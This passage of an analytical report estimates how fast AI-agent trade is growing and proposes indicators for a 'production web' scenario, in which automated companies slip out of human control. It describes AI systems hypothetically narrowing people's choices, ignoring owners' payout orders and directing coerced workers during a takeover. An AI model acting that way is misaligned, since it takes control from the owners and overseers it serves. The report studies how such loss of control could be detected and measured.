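where *p* measures outside influence and *q* measures imitation. Suppose 1,000 companies will eventually use agents to buy supplies, with *p* at 3% a year and *q* at 40%. In the first year, 30 companies adopt because of outside influence. In the second, each of the other 970 has a 3% chance of adopting for the same reason, plus 1.2% from imitation, so about 41 adopt. New adoptions keep rising until the eighth year, when there are about 115, and then fall because few companies are left. With no outside influence, the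 Bass model becomes the logistic equation.

The model assumes that many people or companies decide separately, so it fits the payments on Base poorly. Ling and colleagues found that most of the largest sudden changes in the daily count came from single operators. A group of accounts that paid themselves added about 1.96 million payments a day when it started on 13 November 2025, and the count fell by about 1.79 million a day when it stopped two weeks later. The release of a new version of x402 in December, the kind of outside influence Bass had in mind, had no visible effect.

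Bass also counted only first adoptions, and in his basic model nobody leaves. The model is therefore unsuitable for payment totals, which consist mostly of repeat purchases, and for sellers, most of whom stop after a month. Bitquery found that nine in ten of the accounts that received payments on Base in August 2026 were new. With that share of new accounts each month, a cumulative count of sellers would keep rising even if the number active each month stayed the same.

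An S-curve fitted to early data can mislead even when the model suits the market. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined studies that used the Bass model and similar ones to estimate an unknown ceiling. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters at the last observation, which implied that growth was nearly over. This is probably because a few slow months in noisy data look much like the start of levelling off. For example, the online share of US retail stayed at 3.6% throughout 2008 and is now about five times as high.

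Van den Bulte and Lilien also noted that the estimated strength of imitation tends to fall as researchers add later data and to be lower when the estimated ceiling is higher. The logistic example has the same trade-off, because the curve with the higher ceiling needed slightly slower growth to match the same past. If early fits of agent trade erred in the usual way, they would predict growth that was too fast at first and then stopped too soon, so a low estimated ceiling is weak evidence that agent trade will stay small.

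Estimates of the Bass model are generally very inaccurate until the data include the peak in new adoptions. On a logistic curve, absolute growth peaks at half the ceiling. If the ceiling were 50% of all trade, analysts could not estimate that ceiling with much confidence until agents handled about a quarter of all trade.

### How many doublings to $300 billion

Analysts can calculate how long agent trade would take to reach a given size at a constant growth rate without knowing the ceiling, as long as the ceiling is well above that size. Ling and colleagues' bounds on independent x402 trade come to about $0.25 million and $26 million a year. A convenient target is $300 billion a year, nearly 1% of US GDP. The comparison with GDP only indicates scale, because agents mostly buy goods and services that companies use up in production, which GDP leaves out.

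To reach $300 billion, $26 million has to grow about 11,000-fold, or 13.5 doublings. Starting from $0.25 million takes about 20 doublings.

| Doubling time | Starting from $26 million | Starting from $0.25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3.4 years | 5 years |
| Six months | 6.7 years | 10 years |
| One year | 13.5 years | 20 years |

The bounds are averages over a period centred on early February 2026, so the projections start from then. Trade would reach $300 billion between mid-2029 and early 2031 if it doubled every quarter, or between 2039 and 2046 if it doubled every year.

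A reliable growth rate would be more useful than a more exact total for estimating when agent trade might become large. The hundredfold uncertainty about the present size amounts to fewer than seven doublings, or about 20 months if trade doubles every quarter. But if trade doubles every year instead, every estimate of the time needed to reach a given size becomes four times as long.

Doubling every quarter means growing 16-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew about that fast between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, so such growth is possible for a popular new product. But its revenue doubled between five and six times in that period, and agent trade would need to double at least 13 times in a row. The online share of US retail took about two years to double for the first time and longer for each doubling after that.

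### How fast agent trade is growing

No doubling time for agent trade is well established, because the answer depends on what the analyst counts and when.

| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Value on all blockchains, excluding wash trading (Sandmark) | November 2025 to July 2026 | Doubling about every three months |
| Value on Base, excluding wash trading (Sandmark) | March to July 2026 | Roughly flat |
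| Payments on blockchains with full records for 2026 (Bitquery) | January to August 2026 | Doubling every four to five months |
| Value on the same blockchains (Bitquery) | January to August 2026 | Almost none |
| Paying accounts on Base (Ling and colleagues) | October 2025 to January 2026 | Down 92% |
| Spending by likely agents (Hodge) | 2026 | No clear trend |

The first row is the best evidence for very fast growth. Sandmark, using data from the analytics firm Artemis, put payments in July 2026 at $32.0 million after removing suspected wash trading, over six times the figure for November. But about 89% of that was on Polygon, which had no recorded volume between March and May. The other blockchains together handled less than $4 million, compared with about $5 million for the whole market in November.

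Polygon's growth seems to come more from a few large users arriving than from wider adoption. Sandmark noted that Polygon handled between 224,000 and 248,000 payments almost every day in July, which suggests one large automated process. Polygon was also refunding network fees under a $1 million programme. Across all blockchains, the average payment rose from 6 cents in January to $1.92 in July, so the new payments are probably for different things than the earlier ones. Bitquery attributed most of Polygon's value in August to a trading venue, which would explain much of this change. A new business can multiply the total when it arrives, but it can't repeat that growth every quarter.

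Even the flat result for Base is uncertain. Sandmark reported monthly values between $1.4 million and $2.2 million since March, with July at the top of the range. If March was at the bottom, the value rose by 57% in four months, which is a doubling about every six months. But if each monthly figure could be wrong by 25% in either direction, the true trend could be anything from a slight fall to a doubling every three months.

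The number of payments on Base rose 16-fold between October and November 2025, the fastest growth in the record. Another month at that rate would have meant about a billion payments in December, but there were 43 million, so the growth rate was not a useful guide even to the next month. Almost half of the increase came from three accounts that paid themselves and stopped doing so before the end of November.

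If trade between agents were doubling every quarter, the $5,000 to $11,000 a month that Hodge attributed to likely agents should have risen about fourfold over six months. Hodge's test could have missed some of the growth, but the only series meant to isolate trade between agents shows no sign of steady exponential growth.

### How much warning a 1% share would give

Agent trade could look unimportant for years and then quickly become a large part of the economy. If its share of trade doubles every six months, it will grow from 1% to 32% in two and a half years.

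| Doubling time | From 0.1% to 1% | From 1% to 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 10 months | 15 months |
| Six months | 20 months | 2.5 years |
| One year | 3.3 years | 5 years |

These times assume that growth doesn't slow as the share approaches its ceiling. On a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of six months, going from 1% to 32% takes about 3.2 years if the ceiling is 50% and about 2.8 years if it is 100%. The slowdown adds a few months of warning, but nobody could count on it without knowing the ceiling.

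Officials would spend part of the warning time waiting for data. Suppose the share doubles every six months, a statistical office publishes its figures three months late, and officials wait for three more quarterly figures to confirm the first. By then, a year after the share reached 1%, it is already 4%, and 18 months remain before it reaches 32%. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A law that took as long would need a formal proposal when the share was about a third of 1% to be in force before the share reached 32%.

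This is a good argument for measuring agent trade while it is small, but it doesn't show that a large share would be dangerous. Automating production takes longer than automating orders, so the warning time could be much longer for a production web than for agent purchasing, unless the factories were already automated and only the purchasing decisions still needed people.

### What the market forecasts count

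Some published forecasts imply that agent trade will become enormous within a few years. In the best known, the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028 AI agents would be intermediaries in 90% of buying between businesses, sending more than $15 trillion of spending through "AI agent exchanges".

Independent x402 trade would need 19 to 26 doublings to reach the $15 trillion in Gartner's forecast. To do so by the end of 2028, it would have to double every six to eight weeks from early 2026. Nothing in the payment records has grown nearly that fast for that long. But this doesn't refute the forecast, because Gartner's figure covers much more than x402 payments.

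An agent can be an intermediary without choosing what to buy. Gartner's *AI’s Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think* says that companies will have to make their products readable by machines, and that optimising for agents will replace optimising for search engines. This suggests that the 90% includes purchases in which an agent only finds and compares products before a person chooses. The forecast is also about buying, so the seller could be an ordinary company with a human sales team. Agent-only commerce would be a fraction of the $15 trillion, possibly a very small one.

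The 90% and the $15 trillion are unlikely to cover the same purchases either. If $15 trillion were 90% of all buying between businesses, the total would be about $17 trillion. Companies worldwide buy far more than that from one another each year, and American manufacturers alone shipped nearly $6 trillion of goods in 2018. The 90% may therefore count purchases made with any help from an agent, while the $15 trillion covers only those that pass through particular exchanges.

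Much of the $15 trillion could also be existing trade. American manufacturers took nearly $4 trillion of orders electronically in 2018. If companies connected agents to the systems that place those orders, trillions of dollars would move into Gartner's category without anyone buying anything new. Companies in an existing market can change their software much faster than a new market can grow to the same size, so this is the most plausible way for the forecast to come true. Gartner also predicted that incompatible standards would keep agents from acting as "true economic actors", which is hard to reconcile with a $15 trillion market in which agents make the decisions.

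The $300 billion target falls within Morgan Stanley's forecast for US online shopping through agents in 2030, but most of those purchases would be for people, and many would need a person's approval.

Chainalysis has made a vaguer forecast. Eric Jardine, its head of research, told Grigera Naón that the trend was "likely to be exponential", because activity attracts more activity. The article supports this with the total number of x402 payments on Base, which grew from roughly 1,500 to over 138 million in about 15 months, doubling about every four weeks.

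Nearly all of those doublings happened before 2026. In Ling and colleagues' data, the total rose 23%, from about 111 million at the end of December to 137 million by 23 June. At that rate, it would take more than a year and a half to double. The total also does not measure the value of the payments.

Jardine's reasoning is similar to the imitation part of the Bass model. It would make sense if buyers attracted sellers and sellers attracted buyers, but there is little sign of that so far. Ling and colleagues found that none of the ten sellers advertising at least 100 services in Coinbase's catalogue had earned $100,000, and that none of the six sellers who had earned more than that advertised more than 58 services. In any case, every S-curve is nearly exponential at first, so Jardine could be right about the next few years whether agent trade ends up at 1% of the economy or at 50%.

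### Whether forecasters expect too little from AI

Recent experience with AI is a reason not to dismiss high forecasts too quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

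| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
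| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Not large by now (most forecasters) | Not large |

The errors were even greater for mathematical research. In December 2024, the median forecast of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

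The forecasters erred most about what AI can do and less about how much people use it. Agent trade is a form of use, because it depends on companies changing how they buy as well as on what agents can do. Most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 could even be too high.

Test scores also have a known ceiling of 100%, and the questions mostly stay the same from year to year. A forecaster who underestimated progress on FrontierMath knew the maximum score but misjudged how fast scores would rise. The ceiling for agent trade could be almost anything, and a new trading venue can change the total in a month.

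The results in the table are also less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, so forecasts on many questions were too low at once. This is closer to one large surprise than to many separate ones, so it is weaker evidence that forecasters will make the same mistake about a different kind of question.

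The revenue figures are the most relevant to trade. They show that businesses can increase their spending on AI faster than most forecasters expected, and part of that spending pays for agents' work. But the revenue comes from people and companies that already had uses for AI. It doesn't show that agents have much to buy from one another, and whether they do is the main doubt about x402.

Todd's results give good reason to expect agents to become competent buyers soon. The agents that accepted the first offer in Magentic Marketplace used models from 2025, and newer models may already choose more carefully. If so, companies would have less reason to keep having a person approve each purchase, and agent trade could start growing quickly from a very low level.

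Todd also learned to pay more attention to ratios. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, as it is in the early part of a logistic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If the share of trade that independent agents carry out rose from 0.01% to 0.02% in six months, and to 0.04% in the next six, most people would see no change in the economy, but the two doublings would be the first good evidence of a doubling time.

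## Which thresholds would count for or against the scenario

A reliable doubling time would help predict when agent trade might become large, but it wouldn't show whether people were losing control of production. There is no widely accepted way to measure such a loss of control, as Moon and Boudreaux (2026) point out in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the US research organisation RAND. The attempts so far still help in choosing thresholds, because they show which figures are easy to misread.

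### Existing measures of disempowerment

Moon and Boudreaux start by asking who can settle a decision. In social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, a coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The report proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether they consist of people or AI systems.

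A company might require two of its three directors to approve each large purchase. If software replaces one director, it still needs a person's agreement to make one. If software replaces a second director, the two programs can approve large purchases even if the remaining person objects. Each replacement removes one human director, but people lose control of these purchases only at the second.

Software can also gain influence without a vote. If it shows three human directors only two of ten possible suppliers, the voting coalitions stay the same, but the software has already ruled out the other eight. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. He and his colleagues are also developing "agency audits" to estimate how each new model would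 affect human decisions.

A low override rate is ambiguous, just as a manager who accepts nearly every recommendation may simply be getting good advice. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, raises the same objection to adoption figures, since if everyone uses AI to write code, they may simply be getting more done. The post suggests interviewing users, testing whether they can predict what a system will do, and sending approvers examples they ought to reject. One commenter replied that planted examples mostly catch the failures testers expect, and could miss an approver who sees a problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or a company that reacts too slowly.

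Interviews aren't reliable on their own either, since employees in Project Deal hardly noticed when a weaker agent got them worse prices.

Other measures address different questions. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website, collects indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, so it faces the same objection as adoption figures. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes measuring how much power different parties have to shape AI. It could show one company gaining power relative to another, which is different from software gaining power relative to people. *Human empowerment in an AI society* counts any loss of causal influence by people or the values they endorse as disempowerment, which, read literally, includes a driver's use of cruise control.

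*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a narrower classification that Bales proposed in 2024. The classification covers AI systems exercising power over people, making it harder for people to get what they want, or playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. An adoption figure alone can't show that any of these has happened.

A more promising approach asks what people could still do without AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person with an AI adviser:

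disempowerment = what the person could have attained alone − what they can expect to attain with the adviser

For example, someone who could have earned $70,000 alone and expects $90,000 with advice has an index of −$20,000, so the adviser has helped. If they later forget how to do the work and could earn only $30,000 without advice, the index stays the same, because it is based on their ability at the start. The paper therefore also tracks what the person can still secure by their own choices. It does not cover advisers that change what the person wants.

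For an economy, the equivalent is what people could still produce if the agents stopped. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to make the decisions. A company could test this by having its staff handle all purchasing for one week a year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A company that passed the test might involve people little from day to day, but its owners could take the decisions back.

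### Seven indicators

The levels in this table are judgements. No production web has ever existed, so nobody can calibrate them against a real case.

| Indicator | Level | Data needed | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Independent agent-only trade reaches 0.1%, 1% and 10% of trade between businesses | Card, bank and blockchain payments, and who controls each party | Companies add agents to existing ordering systems | Large companies make most things in-house |
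| Growth | The number of independent buyers rises for eight quarters without subsidy | Owners of accounts, fees, refunds and rewards | Ordinary businesses find agents convenient | A few hundred companies trade more and more |
| Network shape | Half of the trade by value is between companies that both buy from and sell to other agents, with money returning through longer chains | Each company's payments across all systems | An ordinary supply chain | Members merge, or pay in ways nobody can link |
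| Physical reach | Automated producers of energy, materials, machines and repairs get over 80% of their inputs from one another, without staff | Supply-chain audits that include wages and equipment | Machines that people built have not yet worn out | The network buys from people only because it is cheaper |
| Labour | AI's supply chain depends on fewer than 100,000 people | A map of the whole chain, updated every year | Auditors overlook contractors | Millions of people work but only follow software's instructions |
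| Approval | Approvers of large purchases catch fewer than half of the bad orders that auditors plant | Regular tests with planted orders | Approvers rely on a later check that works | Software has already removed the best options |
| Control of money | No person sets a budget for two years, and the company does not carry out an order to pay out profits | Board records, accounts and trial orders | A loan agreement forbids the payout | Owners never give the order |

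### Scale and growth

US companies' purchases from one another usually come to about three quarters of GDP, or very roughly $25 trillion a year in 2026. That puts the three levels of scale at about $25 billion, $250 billion and $2.5 trillion a year. Even the lowest is about a thousand times the upper estimate for independent x402 trade on Base, which is about $26 million a year.

At 0.1%, one new customer or trading venue could no longer account for the total. At its August 2026 rate, the venue that seems to have dominated payments on Polygon that month would handle about $1 billion a year, which is 4% of $25 billion. The 0.1% mark would also be a good point for statistical offices to start collecting the data for the other indicators.

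Regulators should already be able to inspect what agents buy by the time agent trade reaches a 1% share, because with a six-month doubling time the share could reach 32% about two and a half years later. At 10%, agent trade would be about 60 times Anthropic's annualized spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Agents would probably have to buy many physical goods and ordinary services to reach that total.

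None of these levels would be much evidence of a production web. American manufacturers took nearly $4 trillion of orders electronically in 2018, so agents could pass the 10% level by taking over about two thirds of such orders, provided software also made the sellers' decisions. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Leibo, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) expect a vast agent economy that is highly permeable, meaning it stays closely connected to the human one. Such an economy could reach all three levels without becoming self-contained.

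The growth threshold is meant to separate lasting adoption from promotions and other temporary causes. If the number of buyers were equally likely to rise or fall each quarter, eight rises in a row would happen about once in 256 tries. Eight quarters is about how long part of online retail's pandemic jump took to fade. The growth should also continue without refunds or token rewards.

A broader market should also spread its payments across more buyers. Ling and colleagues measured concentration on Base with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all buyers make the same number of payments and close to 1 if a few make nearly all of them. It was 0.99 in the last quarter of 2025, 0.93 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.97 in the second. A steady fall to well below 0.9 would support the claim that the market was broadening.

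Requiring eight consecutive rises may be too strict during a recession, since online retail would have failed a similar test in 2008. If the number of independent buyers stops rising while overall business trade is falling, the count of consecutive rises should pause instead of starting again.

### Network shape and physical production

At 50%, trade among companies that both buy from and sell to agents would equal trade with companies that only buy or only sell. Base is far below that, since its 20 largest stars account for 93% of payments. But nearly all ordinary companies both buy and sell, so reaching the threshold would only show that agent trade resembled an ordinary economy. Failing to reach it would be more informative, provided the data covered every payment system.

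Even then, the trade could be hidden inside large companies. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that AI's economic effects depend on how well agents work together as well as on their individual skills. In a note about the essay, Imas explains that better coordination could remove the usual limit on a company's size.

The 80% level for physical production follows from how much an ordinary producer spends on labour. Leontief's recipe for raw materials uses 34 cents of goods and 29 cents of labour per dollar of output, so goods make up 54% of these two inputs. A mining network that still employed people at this rate could be at most 54% self-contained, even if its members supplied all the goods. To reach 80%, it would have to cut labour costs to 8.5 cents, a drop of about 70%. Industries with different costs would need somewhat different levels.

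A network at 80% still wouldn't meet Critch's definition, because it would buy a fifth of its inputs from outside, perhaps including some it couldn't do without. But a threshold of 100% would give no advance warning.

### Labour, approval and control of money

The labour level uses Cotra's count of the people AI can't do without, which she guessed at tens of millions today. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that if AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a takeover might succeed with a small number of coerced workers or willing helpers. A level of 100,000 would give some warning before that point.

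A large workforce wouldn't prove that people were in charge. Cotra and Lee discussed workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI system tells them. Lee thought this could become possible at least a decade before robots could replace those workers economically, although he hoped people wouldn't accept it. The labour indicator alone would not detect such a society, so it has to be used with the tests of approval and money.

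Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before market structure or employment, so wages may give an early signal. But ordinary automation could also lower wages, so a fall would be a reason to check the other indicators, not a threshold in itself.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted that people would at first be reluctant to let agents buy things unsupervised, but that automatic approval of small purchases would become normal within a few years. That could happen simply because agents had become reliable, so it would be weak evidence about control. Auditors should therefore plant bad orders among large purchases, such as new equipment or long contracts.

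An approver who catches fewer than half of the bad orders lets more through than she stops. Auditors could test for this with only 20 bad orders, because an approver who normally catches 90% of them has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing ten or more. The orders should include some that look profitable but harm the owner, because a test made up of obvious errors would be too easy.

Most companies set budgets once a year, so two years without a budget set by humans means that more than one was missed. The owner may still be content, or may prefer reinvestment as Amazon's shareholders did, so the threshold also requires a failed payout order. If an automated company ignores a lawful order to pay out money it has, its owners' control is in serious doubt.

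### Three updates

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a production web will form within 20 years. The table uses the likelihood ratio to show how each of three observations would change this estimate and two others. The probabilities are illustrative, and each row starts again from the original estimate.

| Observation | Probability if a web is coming | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | 1% becomes | 5% becomes | 20% becomes |
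|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-only trade is small in 2026 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96% | 4.8% | 19% |
| Trade doubles every year for three years | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 31% |
| Physical producers get over 80% of their inputs from one another, without staff | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 | 23% | 61% | 88% |

A small agent-only market in 2026 is almost no evidence for or against the scenario, because a production web would take years to build and most new payment systems start small. Three years of doubling would support the scenario only weakly, because demand from ordinary companies that liked the service could produce the same growth.

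The physical network is much stronger evidence. Its probability is only 0.6 if a web is coming, because production might stay inside a few companies, or the web's companies might buy more than a fifth of their inputs from outside it. If no web is coming, companies would probably keep some staff and buy from whoever was cheapest, so a network this closed would be rare.

Multiplying all three ratios would count some evidence twice, because a physical network of that kind would already have produced years of growing trade.

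Different assumptions affect some of these results far more than others.

| Changed assumption | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all webs would already show large trade in 2026 (0.5 instead of 0.95) | 0.51 | 2.6% |
| The web is Critch's version 1d, and its timetable began in May 2025 (0.05 instead of 0.95) | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Popular new services often double for three years (0.8 instead of 0.5) | 1.1 | 5.6% |
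| They rarely do (0.2 instead of 0.5) | 4.5 | 19% |
| Ordinary automation sometimes creates closed physical networks (0.1 instead of 0.02) | 6 | 24% |
| Auditors wrongly report such a network 5% of the time | 9 | 32% |
| The question is whether people lose control, and owners could well stay in charge of such a network (0.3 instead of 0.02) | 2 | 9.5% |

The result for 2026 holds unless the version of the scenario being tested has an early timetable. Growth also remains fairly weak evidence. Raising a 5% estimate to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 19, so the chance of three years of doubling without a production web would have to be about 5% or less. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than doubling each year, so such a low probability is hard to defend.

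The physical result is the most sensitive to audit errors. If the audit is wrong one time in 20, the result loses most of its strength as evidence, so independent auditors should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on it.

Closed physical production would be strong evidence that a production web was forming, but much weaker evidence that people were losing control, because Christiano's fully automated companies could produce the same network and still obey their shareholders. If companies failed to carry out payout orders, that would be better evidence of lost control.

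### What would count against the scenario

The absence of a production web counts against the scenario only if one could have formed, which depends on two conditions. Agents must be able to run companies, meaning that agent-run businesses without a sponsor earn about as much as human-run competitors. The law must also let software sign contracts, hold accounts and buy supplies without individual approval. Andon Labs' trials hadn't met the first condition by November 2026.

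The scenario would be doubtful if, after both conditions had held for several years, people still bought most finished goods (directly or through governments), approvers still caught most planted orders, companies still paid out profits when their owners asked, and AI's supply chain still needed millions of people.

How many years this takes depends on how fast a web should appear. Suppose that if the scenario is right, the first clear signs have a 30% chance of appearing in each year after agents become able and free to run companies. There would then be a 17% chance of seeing none for five years. Those five quiet years would lower the scenario's estimated probability from 20% to 4%, assuming quiet is certain if the scenario is wrong. One quiet year would lower it only to 15%. If the yearly chance is 10% instead, five quiet years would lower it from 20% to 13%.

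In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers will race to automate once AI can handle every part of its own production. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If AI had this ability for five years and its supply chain still needed millions of people, she would have been wrong about the pace. But she also expects an ambiguous period when a few people do occasional tasks and nobody knows how replaceable they are, which wouldn't settle the question either way.

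Researchers could also test Critch's claim about competition by comparing companies in the same industry that keep human approval with companies that drop it. If the supervised companies lose 10% of their remaining market share each year, they will have lost half of it in under seven years. At 1% a year, the same fall would take 69 years, which would give governments plenty of time to act. If the supervised companies lost no measurable share over several years, that would be strong evidence against the competitive pressure that every version of the scenario depends on.

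A successful legal ban on unsupervised companies would show that countries can cooperate to prevent a production web, which Critch doubts. It would not refute the scenario, because it would not show what would have happened without the ban.

Robotics may give earlier evidence about timing. Over two to three years, Cotra would watch the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoid robots, and Lee would also watch the robots' cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but there were still few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count specialised machines as well as humanoids, and she would expect self-sufficiency later if automation of any kind stopped spreading through AI's supply chain.

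### The charge that the scenario can absorb any result

A critic could say that supporters will treat any result as consistent with the scenario. They can say the web is at an early stage if agent trade stays small, or that it is forming if trade grows. Even generous companies fit the scenario, because Critch's companies supply people with cheap goods until late in the story.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The paper calls a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but none that people can test on earlier ones. In its example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies could be generous or planning to poison everyone. The second explanation isn't plausible without specific evidence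 of a plot, even though it would also explain the cookies.

Choosing probabilities in advance partly answers the charge, because it stops supporters from counting every result in their favour. Someone who gives small trade in 2026 a 95% chance if a web is coming can give large trade only 5%. With the probabilities used above, large trade would have raised the estimated chance of a web from 5% to about 21%. Small trade had to lower it, though only to 4.8%, because the two new estimates, weighted by how likely each result was, must average 5%.

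People who expect owners to stay in control also expected agent trade to be small in 2026, and they can attribute later growth to convenience. Current payment records therefore can't justify high confidence in the production-web scenario or in its opposite.

A commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to the demand for only empirical evidence. Arguments about incentives can also affect the starting probability, because a company that gains customers by removing approvals has a reason to remove them even if no one has measured the effect. But if the argument is sound, the gain should eventually be measurable, and supporters should lower their estimates if it isn't.

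Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to pass through intermediate stages in which people can notice problems and correct them. This applies especially well to a production web because it would need automated mines, power plants and repair crews before it could do without people. Observers could therefore test much of the scenario before it was complete, unlike a plot that AI systems kept hidden until they could win.

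The charge is stronger against the claim that people could stay rich but lose their influence. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared. A supporter could then dismiss any approval by a person as a formality. Both sides could avoid this by agreeing on the tests beforehand. If directors catch planted orders, and a company halves its spending when its owners halve its budget and still survives, supporters should count that as evidence of human control. If they still think the owners' influence is an illusion, they should name another test that the owners would fail.
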